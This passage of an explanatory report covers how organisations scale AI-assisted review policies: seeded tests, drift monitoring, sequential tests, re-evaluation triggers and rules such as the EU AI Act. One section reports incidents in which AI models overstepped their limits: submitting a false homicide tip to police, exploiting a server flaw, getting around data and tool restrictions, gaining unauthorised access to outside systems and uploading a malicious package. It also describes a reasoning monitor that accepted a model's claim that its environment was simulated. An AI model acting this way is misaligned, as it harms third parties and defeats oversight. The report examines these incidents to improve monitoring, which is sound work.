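| Staff can review 900 cases instead of 600 | about 1,176 |

A policy that requires approval of every case fails by delaying refunds. With 1,644 cases and 600 reviews a day, the queue grows by 1,044 cases a day. Losses stay low, but after one week more than 7,000 customers are waiting for refunds.

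Srivastava also compares other designs for the planned volume. In the most profitable one, software checks every refund and passes suspicious ones to a person. This design would be worth about $2 million a year more than the current manual process, but its expected loss of $333,033 exceeds the limit by 11%. It stays within the limit if the organisation handles at most 1,400 cases a day, which reduces the yearly benefit to about $1.7 million. If refunds are instead checked after payment, the expected loss is about $1 million, even if the organisation recovers half of the money it finds.

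The share of cases that need review can also limit how many cases a deployment can handle. In *READY or Not*, two AI models were almost equally accurate at auditing medical records, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one model's cases and only 29.6% of the other's. A team that can review 600 cases a day could therefore support about 1,530 cases a day at the higher review rate and 2,030 at the lower.

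### When pilot results count at a larger scale

The formula assumes recall stays at 85%, although the coding testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Srivastava's rules allow up to sixfold growth, and going from 300 to 1,644 cases a day is 5.5-fold. But the organisation must also justify carrying the 85% over from the pilot and estimate how much recall will fall.

The best evidence is a seeded test at the new volume, in which someone plants unsafe cases for reviewers to find. If reviewers catch all 59 planted cases, the organisation can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of cases like these. This is the rule of three again, since 3/59 is about 5%. To show with the same confidence that reviewers catch at least 90%, 29 planted cases are enough if they miss none, and 46 if they miss one. Waiting for real unsafe cases takes much longer. If 1% of cases are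 unsafe, an organisation would need 7,211 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing 59 unsafe ones.

The source of the evidence can change the decision. Suppose the refund company hires enough staff for 1,451 reviews a day, and its reviewers caught all 59 planted cases during the pilot:

| Evidence about recall | Recall credited | Expected yearly loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot test only, with no estimate of how recall will change | None | Not calculated | Extend the pilot |
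| Pilot test, with an estimate that recall will fall to 85% of its former level | 72% | $434,826 | Extend the pilot |
| The same test result at the planned volume | 85% | $299,774 | Expand, if the other checks also pass |

The credited recall never exceeds the company's planned 85%, even when the test suggests that reviewers did better. Srivastava also forbids using an estimate of savings in place of an estimate of recall. A company might show that each refund still saves 85% as much staff time at the larger volume, but this does not show that reviewers still catch the same share of unsafe refunds.

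The company cannot test reviewers at the planned volume before it expands, as the rule seems to require, but it can come close by expanding in steps. With its current staff, it could grow to 900 cases a day and stay within the limit of 921. Reviewers handled only 300 cases a day in the pilot, half of their capacity, but at 900 they would be fully occupied. A seeded test at that point would show how well they work under a full load. If the company then hired more people and kept each person's workload the same, it could reasonably argue that the result still applied, at least once the new staff had the same training.

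The evidence for a policy also has to be independent of the decision to choose it. Suppose a company tries 20 automation rules on the same pilot cases. If none is good enough and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. *READY or Not* therefore chooses a policy on one set of cases, then tests it on a separate set without changing it. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) handles the same problem by testing all the candidate rules at once, using pilot answers that experts have graded. A company could demand 95% confidence that no more than 2% of the answers released without review are wrong. Among the rules that meet this standard, the method picks the one that automates the most work. Both approaches protect against lucky results, but their guarantees cover only cases like those in the evaluation.

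### Inputs that are hard to know

A seeded test can measure recall, but not the share of real cases that are unsafe or the average loss per unsafe case. Srivastava's check does not test these two inputs, and all the numbers in the refund example are synthetic. The example shows that the arithmetic works, but testing whether the formula predicts real losses would require field data.

Random error in the estimated unsafe rate is manageable. A month-long pilot with 300 cases a day would contain about 90 unsafe refunds if the true rate were 1%. Even if staff found all of them, the plausible range for the rate would be about 0.8% to 1.2%, which puts the maximum volume between about 850 and 1,030 cases a day. The choice of pilot users could cause a larger error. If invited customers submit unsafe claims half as often as the public, a company that relies on the pilot will set its limit at about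 1,332 cases a day when it should be 921.

A pilot can underestimate the average loss when a few rare cases account for much of it. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 unsafe refunds cost $150 each and the other costs $50,150, for an average of $200. A pilot with 90 unsafe refunds has a 91% chance of including none of the $50,150 ones. If it includes none, the company would estimate the average at $150 and set its limit at about 1,058 cases a day. At that volume, the true expected loss would be about $400,000 a year, a third more than the company accepts.

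Growth can also raise the unsafe rate by making fraud more attractive. In another of Srivastava's examples, a customer gains 2 units from a false claim that succeeds, loses 3 if reviewers detect it, and gains 0.3 from behaving honestly. Cheating is the better choice if the chance of detection is below 34%. If reviewers check 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the false claims among them, the chance of detection falls from 34% at 1,500 cases a day to 31% at 1,644. Customers who had no reason to cheat during the pilot would now have one, even though the company had not relaxed any rule.

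A cautious company could repeat the calculation with less favourable inputs. If 1.2% of cases were unsafe and reviewers caught 75%, the limit would be about 790 cases a day. But the warning about upper limits applies here too, because every input taking its worst plausible value at once is much less likely than any one of them doing so.

If a failure is rare and severe and never appeared in the pilot, the unsafe rate would have to come from a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues, which is too rough to set a precise limit. Suppose the forecast is one failure in 100,000 cases, each failure costs $60,000, and nobody reviews the cases. A company that accepts $300,000 in losses a year could then handle about 1,370 cases a day. But a sixfold error is typical in forecasts of the share of highly risky queries, and if the true failure rate were six times the forecast, the company could handle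 only about 228 cases a day.

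## Monitoring for a policy that no longer fits

The refund company's limit of 921 cases a day depends on estimates of how many refunds are unsafe, what they cost and how many of them reviewers catch. All three quantities can change after the company expands, so it has to keep measuring them. Some measurements arrive within minutes but reveal little about harm. The most informative ones can take months, and for many cases they never arrive.

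### What an organisation can measure after launch

| Measurement | Usual delay | What a change reveals | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as refund amounts or customers' countries | Minutes | New kinds of cases are arriving | Whether the policy handles them well |
| Scores | Minutes | The system rates cases as riskier or safer than before | Whether the scores are right |
| Alarm rate | Minutes to a day | Reviewers will have more or less work | Whether bad cases or false alarms have changed |
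| Reviewers' decisions | Hours to days | Reviewers confirm or override a different share of alarms | Bad cases that raised no alarm |
| True outcomes, such as confirmed fraud | Weeks to months | The actual error rate has changed | Outcomes of cases that nobody followed up |

The alarm rate is much more useful alongside reviewers' decisions. If alarms double and reviewers still confirm the same share, bad cases have probably become more common. If the confirmed share halves instead, the extra alarms are false.

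Reviewers' decisions can also reveal a large change quickly. When prevalence fell in the filter example, the share of correct alarms dropped from 83% to 9%. Out of 20 alarms, careful reviewers would confirm about 17 in the pilot and about two after the expansion, so the first 20 alarms after the expansion would be enough to reveal the change. But this works only while reviewers read the cases. A falling override rate could mean the system has improved or reviewers have started to approve everything, as many of the coding testers did.

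### Why missed cases leave no record

Staff investigate the cases that a system flags but rarely look at the ones it approves, so they usually learn that an approval was wrong only if someone complains. The owner of a stolen card may complain, but a customer who gets a refund with a false claim will not.

Suppose a company handles 10,000 refunds a month. Its filter flags 500, and staff find that 400 of these are improper. Another 50 improper refunds get through unnoticed, so the filter catches 89%. Then fraudsters discover a kind of false claim that the filter scores too low to flag, and the number of improper refunds that get through rises from 50 to 500. The filter now catches only 44%, but the company's records still show 500 flagged refunds, 400 of them improper.

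A random audit of approved refunds would expose the change. If auditors thoroughly check 300 of the 9,500 approved refunds, they should find one or two improper ones before the change and about 16 after it. Each improper refund found represents about 32 (9,500/300), so finding 16 would imply about 500 improper refunds in total, with a plausible range of roughly 300 to 800. Auditors will also miss some. If a test with planted cases shows that they catch 85%, finding 16 suggests that the sample contained about 19.

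The audit has to select cases at random, or at least with known probabilities, because complaints would not lead staff to these false claims.

Simple random audits work poorly when missed cases are very rare. After the expansion in the filter example, only one unflagged case in almost 20,000 is bad. An organisation can audit more of the cases with high scores and correct for this by weighting each bad case it finds:

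estimated number of missed cases = sum of 1/πᵢ over the bad cases found

Here πᵢ is the chance that the audit would select case *i*. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed cases are among the 10,000 unflagged cases with the highest scores. If staff audit 2,500 of those, they will find about ten bad cases, each of which counts as four. If they also audit 2,500 of the remaining 979,060, each bad case they find will count as about 392, but they will probably find none. If they find none, the rule of three means that group could still contain nearly 1,200 bad cases. The audit therefore gives a good estimate of the misses near the threshold but only a loose upper limit on the rest.

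Outcome data can also be missing for cases that a policy blocks. A payment company can let through a small random share of flagged low-value payments and see how many are fraudulent, but a hospital cannot ethically withhold treatment from random patients for the same purpose.

### Two measures of drift

Since true outcomes arrive late, many organisations monitor whether the inputs or scores have drifted from those of the pilot. The population stability index, or PSI, divides the scores into bands and compares the share of cases in each:

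PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the share of pilot cases in band *i* and *aᵢ* is the share of current cases. The PSI is zero if the two shares match in every band. A common rule of thumb from credit scoring is that a PSI below 0.1 indicates a stable distribution and one above 0.25 indicates a major change.

The filter example shows how misleading this rule can be. With only two bands, the calculation is:

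| Band | Pilot | After expansion | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 94.3% | 98.9% | 0.002 |
| Flagged | 5.7% | 1.1% | 0.076 |

The PSI is 0.078, so the filter counts as stable under the rule of thumb even though most of its alarms are now false. Using more bands would increase the PSI, but in this example it could not exceed 0.19, still below 0.25, because only 4.9% of the cases have changed from bad to good.

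The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bands. For every possible score *x*, it compares the share of cases with a score of at most *x* in each sample, and takes the largest difference:

*D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

With samples of *n* and *m* cases, the test reports a difference at the 5% level if *D* is greater than about 1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*). This limit shrinks as the samples grow. The PSI has a different problem, because random variation alone makes it large in small samples:

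| Cases in each sample | Distance *D* that raises an alarm | Average PSI with ten bands if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 | about 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | about 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | about 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | about 0.00002 |

With two samples of a million, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raises an alarm if the share of cases below some score has changed by 0.2 percentage points. A public holiday could easily cause such a change without making any decision worse, so a company that runs the test every day will get more alarms as it grows, and its staff may learn to ignore them. But with two samples of 1,000, the test would usually miss the change in the filter example, where the share of cases below any score changes by at most 4.9 percentage points.

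An organisation can avoid the first problem by drawing the same number of cases each time, such as 10,000 a day, whatever the total volume. It should base that number on how large a change would have to be to matter. But even a large change may be harmless. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example in which one of two classes falls from 70% to 30% of cases. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would easily detect that change, but a model that separates the two classes well would continue to work.

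### Checking repeatedly without accumulating false alarms

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will eventually give a false alarm if a company keeps repeating it. If the company tests a fresh sample every week for a year and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

The problem also occurs when each check reuses earlier data. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a standard test with a 10% false-alarm rate and repeated it as a sample grew to 1,000 cases. The share of simulations with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%. One solution is to divide the 10% among all the planned checks, but each check then needs much stronger evidence, so the test takes longer to detect a real problem.

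A sequential test allows someone to check after every case while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit. One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that all is well. Suppose an organisation tolerates errors in up to 5% of cases. It starts with an imaginary $1, multiplies it by 2.9 whenever an audited case turns out to be an error and multiplies it by 0.9 whenever the case is correct. If the true error rate is 5%, the bet is fair:

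0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1

In a fair game, the chance that $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the game lasts. If the organisation raises an alarm at $20, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. If the true error rate is 15% from the start, the money reaches $20 after roughly 50 audited cases on average. At 10%, it takes roughly 300.

Larger problems generally trigger alarms sooner. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that, for one detection method, the expected delay gets shorter as the increase in error gets larger. A small but harmful increase can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, especially if staff audit only a few cases a day.

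### Testing for a harmful rise in error

Podkopaev and Ramdas use sequential tests to look for an increase in a model's error rate and ignore changes that do no harm. Their method needs labels, meaning the correct answers for at least some cases, but these can arrive late. It has four steps:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled cases from before the deployment and calculate an upper bound for the true rate.
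2. Choose how large an increase to tolerate, such as 5 percentage points.
3. As new labels arrive, calculate a lower bound for the current error rate that remains valid no matter how often someone checks it.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound from the first step plus the tolerated increase.

The method requires no assumption about how the cases change. If the increase stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities, for example 5% if each is 2.5%.

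This protection makes the test conservative. In the simulations, 1,000 labelled cases from before the deployment gave an upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. If the measured rate was 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, the lower bound on the current rate would have to exceed 17.5% for the test to detect an increase. A rise to 16% would exceed the tolerance, but the test would probably never detect it. Detecting such increases requires more labelled cases from the pilot or a smaller tolerance.

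Podkopaev and Ramdas first tested the method on simulated data in which the mix of two classes changed. With tighter bounds, the method detected more of the harmful changes and needed fewer cases. In another simulation, one class's share grew gradually, by 10 percentage points after every 200 cases, and the method consistently detected the resulting increase in error.

The next two experiments used real images with artificial damage. In the first, a network trained on clean handwritten digits received clean, blurred, shifted or scribbled-over images in batches of 50, and the test measured whether its error rate rose by 10 points. Over 50 runs, only shifting the digits was consistently harmful, although people would probably find that change the easiest to ignore. In the second, a model listed several possible labels for each photograph, with the aim of including the correct one at least 90%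 of the time. The heaviest fog consistently reduced this rate by more than the tolerated 5 points, but light and moderate fog did not.

These results support the main idea, because a drift test might have raised an alarm for every kind of damage. But the experiments had a correct label for every image, while a company may learn the outcomes of only a few cases. The company would need to audit cases at random to get an unbiased sample of labels.

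For changing data, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent problem. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 12 months and then jumps to 20%. If the company tolerates an average of up to 10%, the average takes another six months to pass that limit, and the alarm comes even later.

A company can shorten this delay by starting a new test at regular intervals and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This makes false alarms possible again in the long run. If the company starts a test every day and each has a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, false alarms are only guaranteed to be at least 20 days apart on average. To guarantee an average gap of at least 1,000 days, each test's chance of ever giving a false alarm must be 0.1%.

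### When correct answers are scarce

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make a small number of labels more useful. A second model guesses the correct answers for unlabelled cases, and the labelled cases are used to correct the error rate those guesses imply. Suppose the guesses imply an error rate of 4% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, they imply 5%, but the true rate is 9%. Adding that 4-point difference to the estimate for the unlabelled cases gives a corrected rate of 8%.

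In its simplest form, the estimate is:

error rate = guessed rate on unlabelled cases + (true rate − guessed rate on labelled cases)

This estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample. A better model reduces its random variation, so an alarm can come sooner.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method with one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. When they gradually added noise to images, the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which used only the labelled cases. A third method, which used no labels, raised no alarm during the test.

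They also monitored a small language model that began to receive harder questions. Its error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the guesses and 530 without. The quality of the second model mattered more here. With GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about step 450 on average, compared with about 509 with a much smaller model.

The guesses shortened the delay modestly, from 200 steps to 160 in the image test and from 250 to 220 in the language test. Zhang and colleagues also generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a company that accepts only 5% would have to wait longer.

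Methods that use no labels have to detect problems indirectly. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test by replacing the missing labels with estimates of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods depend on assumptions about the quality of the model's predictions, which are hard to check without labels.

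Disagreement between models is another possible sign. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a model that can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions. On normal data, they record how often the most divergent version disagrees with the main prediction. After deployment, they repeat the calculation on new cases and raise an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in 90% of the earlier samples.

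They tested this on changes known to make models worse. The table gives the share of tests in which the method detected the problem:

| Data | 10 new cases | 20 new cases | 50 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease patients at other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Newly collected everyday images | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The tissue results are impressive for so few unlabeled cases. The heart disease results are poor and varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases. An older method that compares old and new data detected 98% of the problems using those 50 cases. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the variation is a shortcoming and that their method needs careful tuning. Adjusting one setting can raise the detection rate to 100%, but only by also raising the false-alarm rate to its maximum.

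They also tried the method on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and the method correctly raised few alarms. When a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was used on older patients, its accuracy fell, and the method detected the problem about as well as the best alternatives.

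Label-free monitoring cannot detect a concept shift in which the inputs stay the same. It is therefore best used as an early warning that more cases need auditing, and a lack of alarms is not a reason to stop auditing.

### A false police tip that took ten weeks to find

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The company had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

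Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The rule had this gap from the start, but a test on a few dozen ordinary pages would probably not have revealed it, because few pages have a form where a false entry could mislead a murder investigation.

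Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It notified the police nine days after that, on 7 October (CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). The police called the delay unacceptable. Their system had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it, but Anthropic could not have counted on that.

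Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes this case and others. The company's models also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact.

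Slow detection becomes more costly as a system does more work:

expected failures before anyone acts = cases per day × failure rate × days until someone acts

Suppose a model visits 5,000 pages a day and causes a problem on one in 100,000. It would cause a problem every 20 days on average. At 50,000 pages a day, it would cause one every two days. If the company wants to expect no more than one problem before someone acts, a weekly review of the logs could be adequate in a pilot but too slow after the expansion.

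Anthropic had already missed more serious incidents for longer. In four cases, its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The first three dated back to April at the earliest, and the company began the review that found them on 23 July. According to The Decoder, two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could not have relied on complaints to find these cases.

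The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The company had searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It later discovered that this set left out other tests with internet access, including the one in January. Like an audit that covers only flagged cases, the search missed a failure outside the set it examined.

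Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents but no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic published this result on 9 September. The later discovery of the false tip does not contradict it, because the company considers the false tip much less severe.

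Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the incident that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package. The model had repeatedly described its environment as simulated, and the monitor accepted that description. A monitor that relies on a system's own account of its actions can repeat the system's mistakes, so someone also needs to check independent evidence, such as whether the package appeared on the real internet.

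### Turning a measurement into a trigger

A measurement helps only if somebody has to act on it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations put responsible AI principles into practice. It found many tools for detecting drift and recording decisions, but the tools rarely connected what they detected to a person who had to respond.

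A re-evaluation trigger is an event or measurement, fixed in advance, that requires an organisation to re-examine a policy. It needs a limit, an owner, a deadline and a default action that takes effect if the owner has not decided by the deadline.

The limit has to leave enough time to respond. The refund company's policy stops working at 921 cases a day. If volume grows by 5% a week and a proper re-examination takes three weeks, the company should start when volume reaches:

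921 / 1.05³ ≈ 795 cases a day

At 10% growth a week, the limit would be about 692. A company that expects a jump, such as from a launch in a new country, should re-examine the policy before it happens.

The owner should be a named person with the authority to change or suspend the policy. Waymo's surge alert also depends on having such a person. They shouldn't lose a bonus for slowing the expansion, because that would give them a reason to find the evidence inconclusive.

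The deadline should depend on how much harm could occur in the meantime. Three weeks may be reasonable for small refunds, but a system that can delete a customer's database needs a response within minutes, so software usually has to act first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company introduced after the cybersecurity incidents. It detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

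The default action should reduce possible harm without requiring more of whatever is already scarce. If reviewers are overloaded, sending them every case would make things worse. The refund company could instead limit how many refunds it pays each day and let the rest wait. Customers would complain about the delay, giving managers a reason to finish the re-examination.

For the refund company, a set of triggers could look like this:

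| Measurement | Limit | Owner | Deadline | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cases per day over a week | 795 | Head of operations | Three weeks | Pay at most 900 refunds a day |
| Unsafe share in a month's random reviews, corrected for misses | 1.2% | Head of fraud prevention | One week | Pay at most 700 refunds a day |
| Planted unsafe refunds that reviewers catch, out of 100 | Fewer than 75 | Head of the review team | One week | Pay at most 700 refunds a day |

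These limits leave some room for error. At 795 cases a day, losses would exceed what the company accepts only if more than about 1.4% of refunds were unsafe or reviewers caught fewer than about 64% of the unsafe ones they saw. The limits should also rarely cause false alarms. If the true unsafe share is 1%, an estimate from a month of 600 random reviews a day has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 1.2%, while an estimate from a single week has about a one in eight chance.

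The company should also decide in advance what would end the default action. Bot Mutiny reports that after finding the false tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". That default is sensible, but people could disagree about what counts as "reliably". A clearer condition would be that the monitors catch 59 out of 59 varied planted actions, which would support a catch rate of at least 95% for actions like those.

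A missing measurement should count as a crossed limit. If the review team is too busy to run the monthly seeded test, there will be no result below 75 to trigger an alarm, even though an overloaded team is the most likely to fail.

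## Legal and contractual duties to re-examine a policy

A company that sets its own triggers for reviewing a policy can drop them when they become inconvenient. OpenAI, for example, has promised to assess its thresholds for violent conversations periodically but has not published a schedule. Laws, permits and contracts can make a review compulsory, and they usually tie it to a fixed date, a size limit, a material change or a measured breach.

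| What obliges a review | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Some exemptions for California robotaxi pilots expire after 12 months | The regulator has probably just replaced this rule |
| Size limit | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU get extra duties | In force |
| Material change | US medical device makers need a new submission for significant changes outside an approved plan | In force |
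| Material change | High-risk AI systems in the EU need a new assessment after a "substantial modification" | Adopted in 2024, but start dates are subject to a proposed delay |
| Measured breach | US airlines must review their operations if engines shut down in flight too often | In force |

### California's yearly exemptions

Robotaxi companies in California operate under the rules for charter carriers, some of which make no sense for a car without a driver. Zoox's purpose-built car has no windscreen wipers, rear-view mirrors or speedometer, so the company needed an exemption from the usual vehicle inspection. In the state's pilot programme, such an exemption lasts 12 months, and staff at the Public Utilities Commission can renew it once.

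A yearly review can catch gradual changes that nobody thinks to report. But Commissioner Matthew Baker wrote in *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposal he put to his colleagues in September, that the reviews achieved little in this case. Staff kept re-evaluating the same technical questions, though they had seen no safety problems with the exemptions and nobody had contested them. Baker proposed that an exemption should last as long as the company keeps its authorisation and the facts behind the exemption stay materially the same. Waymo had suggested that a company should only have to notify the Commission if those facts change. Baker preferred Zoox's stricter suggestion that the company should have to file a new application.

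This is reasonable for missing windscreen wipers, because the reason for the exemption doesn't depend on how many cars Zoox runs. It would work less well for a rule that depends on the number of remote assistants. A fleet that grows by 2% a week nearly triples in a year, though no single week's growth would count as a material change.

### The threshold of 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These services must assess the risks they pose to society, including how their recommendation and content moderation systems affect those risks. They must repeat the assessment every year and before they introduce a feature likely to affect those risks critically. They must also have an independent audit every year.

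A service comes under the Act's stricter rules once it is large enough. After that, it needs another assessment only on set dates or for new features, so growth from 50 million users to 200 million adds no further duty.

The size limit also takes effect slowly. Services publish their average user numbers every six months, the European Commission must then designate a service, and the extra duties start four months later. Suppose a service has 30 million users in January and grows by 10% a month. It passes 45 million in June, but its average for the half-year is 39 million. The next report, at the end of December, gives an average of 68 million. Even if the Commission designates the service immediately, the duties begin at the end of April, when it has about 125 million users. The Commission may act earlier on other information, but it would have to look for that information.

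AI products can grow even faster. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 41 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2025, and about 120 million over the following six months.

California set no such limit for robotaxis. The permits the Commission granted in August 2023 let Waymo and its competitor Cruise add as many cars as they wanted, according to The Robot Report's *CPUC votes to grant Cruise, Waymo final permits*. Under those permits, fleet growth alone required no new approval, even though it changes how many requests the remote assistants may receive at once.

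### Medical devices that may change according to a plan

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for makers of AI devices, who may want to retrain them regularly. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

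The FDA's guidance on AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, specific enough for the maker to test each one.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests a new version must pass and how users will learn about the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

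Suppose a company sells a sepsis alarm for adults. Its approved plan allows the company to retrain the model each year and release the new version if, on a fixed set of test records, the model catches at least 80% of cases and wrongly flags at most 10% of other patients. A version that catches 84% and wrongly flags 8% can go to hospitals without a new submission. A version that catches 86% but wrongly flags 12% fails the test, so the company must keep the old one. To use the alarm for children, the company needs a new submission however well the model performs, because the plan covers only adults. It would generally also need a new submission to raise the 10% limit, since that changes the plan.

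In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave a similar example of an intensive care alarm that detects unstable patients. Reducing its false alarms would fall within the plan, but adding a claim that it predicts instability 15 minutes ahead would not.

These plans deal with changes the maker chooses to make. In the spring of 2020, Epic's sepsis formula stayed the same while the patients changed, so a rule about modifications would not have required any action. Makers of regulated devices must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but an alarm that is wrong more often because sepsis has become rarer may not count as any of these. The law allows the FDA to require that a plan include performance requirements and a duty to give notice if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. These requirements could cover the alarm's performance in hospitals after each update.

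### Does growth trigger anything under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act's main duties concern high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must have a plan for post-market monitoring. It must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. If the system no longer meets them, the provider must correct, withdraw or disable it.

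A system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, and it needs a new one after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count if the provider specified them in advance, which is similar to the FDA's approach.

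Growth in users alone is not a substantial modification. If a provider's tool for ranking job applicants goes from ten employers to 1,000, neither the tool nor its purpose has changed. The provider needs a new assessment if it starts to market the tool for deciding which employees to dismiss, because that is a new purpose.

Growth can still trigger duties indirectly. If the new employers' applicants differ from earlier ones and the tool ranks them less accurately, monitoring should reveal this and the provider has to act. Growth may also make human checks harder to keep up. Suppose the original assessment assumed that a person reads every rejected application, and the provider later redesigns the tool so that people read only one in 20. The Act requires human oversight, so this unplanned change could well count as a substantial modification. If an employer stops reading the rejections on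 its own, it would instead violate its duty to follow the provider's instructions.

User numbers matter more directly for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission can subject a model to stricter rules on systemic risk, and the model's reach is one of the criteria. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

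The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set its duties for high-risk systems to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Providers should check whether the delay became law before relying on the later dates, because the duties for hiring tools already apply under the original text.

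### The California attestation dispute

In January 2026, weeks after the San Francisco blackout, California's Public Utilities Commission asked whether a robotaxi company should file a new 30-day attestation when it changes where or how its cars operate. Companies file the attestation when they enter the state's programmes, to confirm that their cars have had at least 30 days of experience on California roads. Waymo did not need to file a new one when it added Los Angeles to its service.

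*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) describes two other checks that expansions already face. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve a larger operating area before the cars use it. A company that charges for driverless rides must also submit an updated passenger safety plan to the Commission if a change would materially affect the plan's approaches.

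Waymo argued that the Commission had introduced the attestation so that cars would gain road experience before they carried passengers. It said this reason does not apply to companies that already have the experience. Zoox also opposed a new attestation. Los Angeles's transportation department wanted one for certain changes, such as a move onto freeways, and for material updates to the safety plan. San Francisco's county transportation authority wanted one for any change in operating conditions that materially affects the plan.

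Baker sided with Waymo. Under his September proposal, a change in operating conditions alone would not require a new attestation. But companies in two further programmes would have to publish where, when, on which types of road, in what weather and at what speeds their cars can drive. They would have to update this information within one business day of a change the DMV approves.

The Commission has probably adopted this part of the proposal. *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026) reports that the Commission voted 5–0 in early December to let robotaxi services serve airports, and Baker's proposal covered airports and attestations together. But the attestation rule may have changed, because Hale also reports that the Commission dropped its own approval step for airport rides, which was still in the September text.

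Waymo's argument is convincing when a company adds a few neighbourhoods with similar streets. It is weaker for freeways, because a car that has driven for years in cities may have had little practice with closed lanes at high speed. In November, the DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

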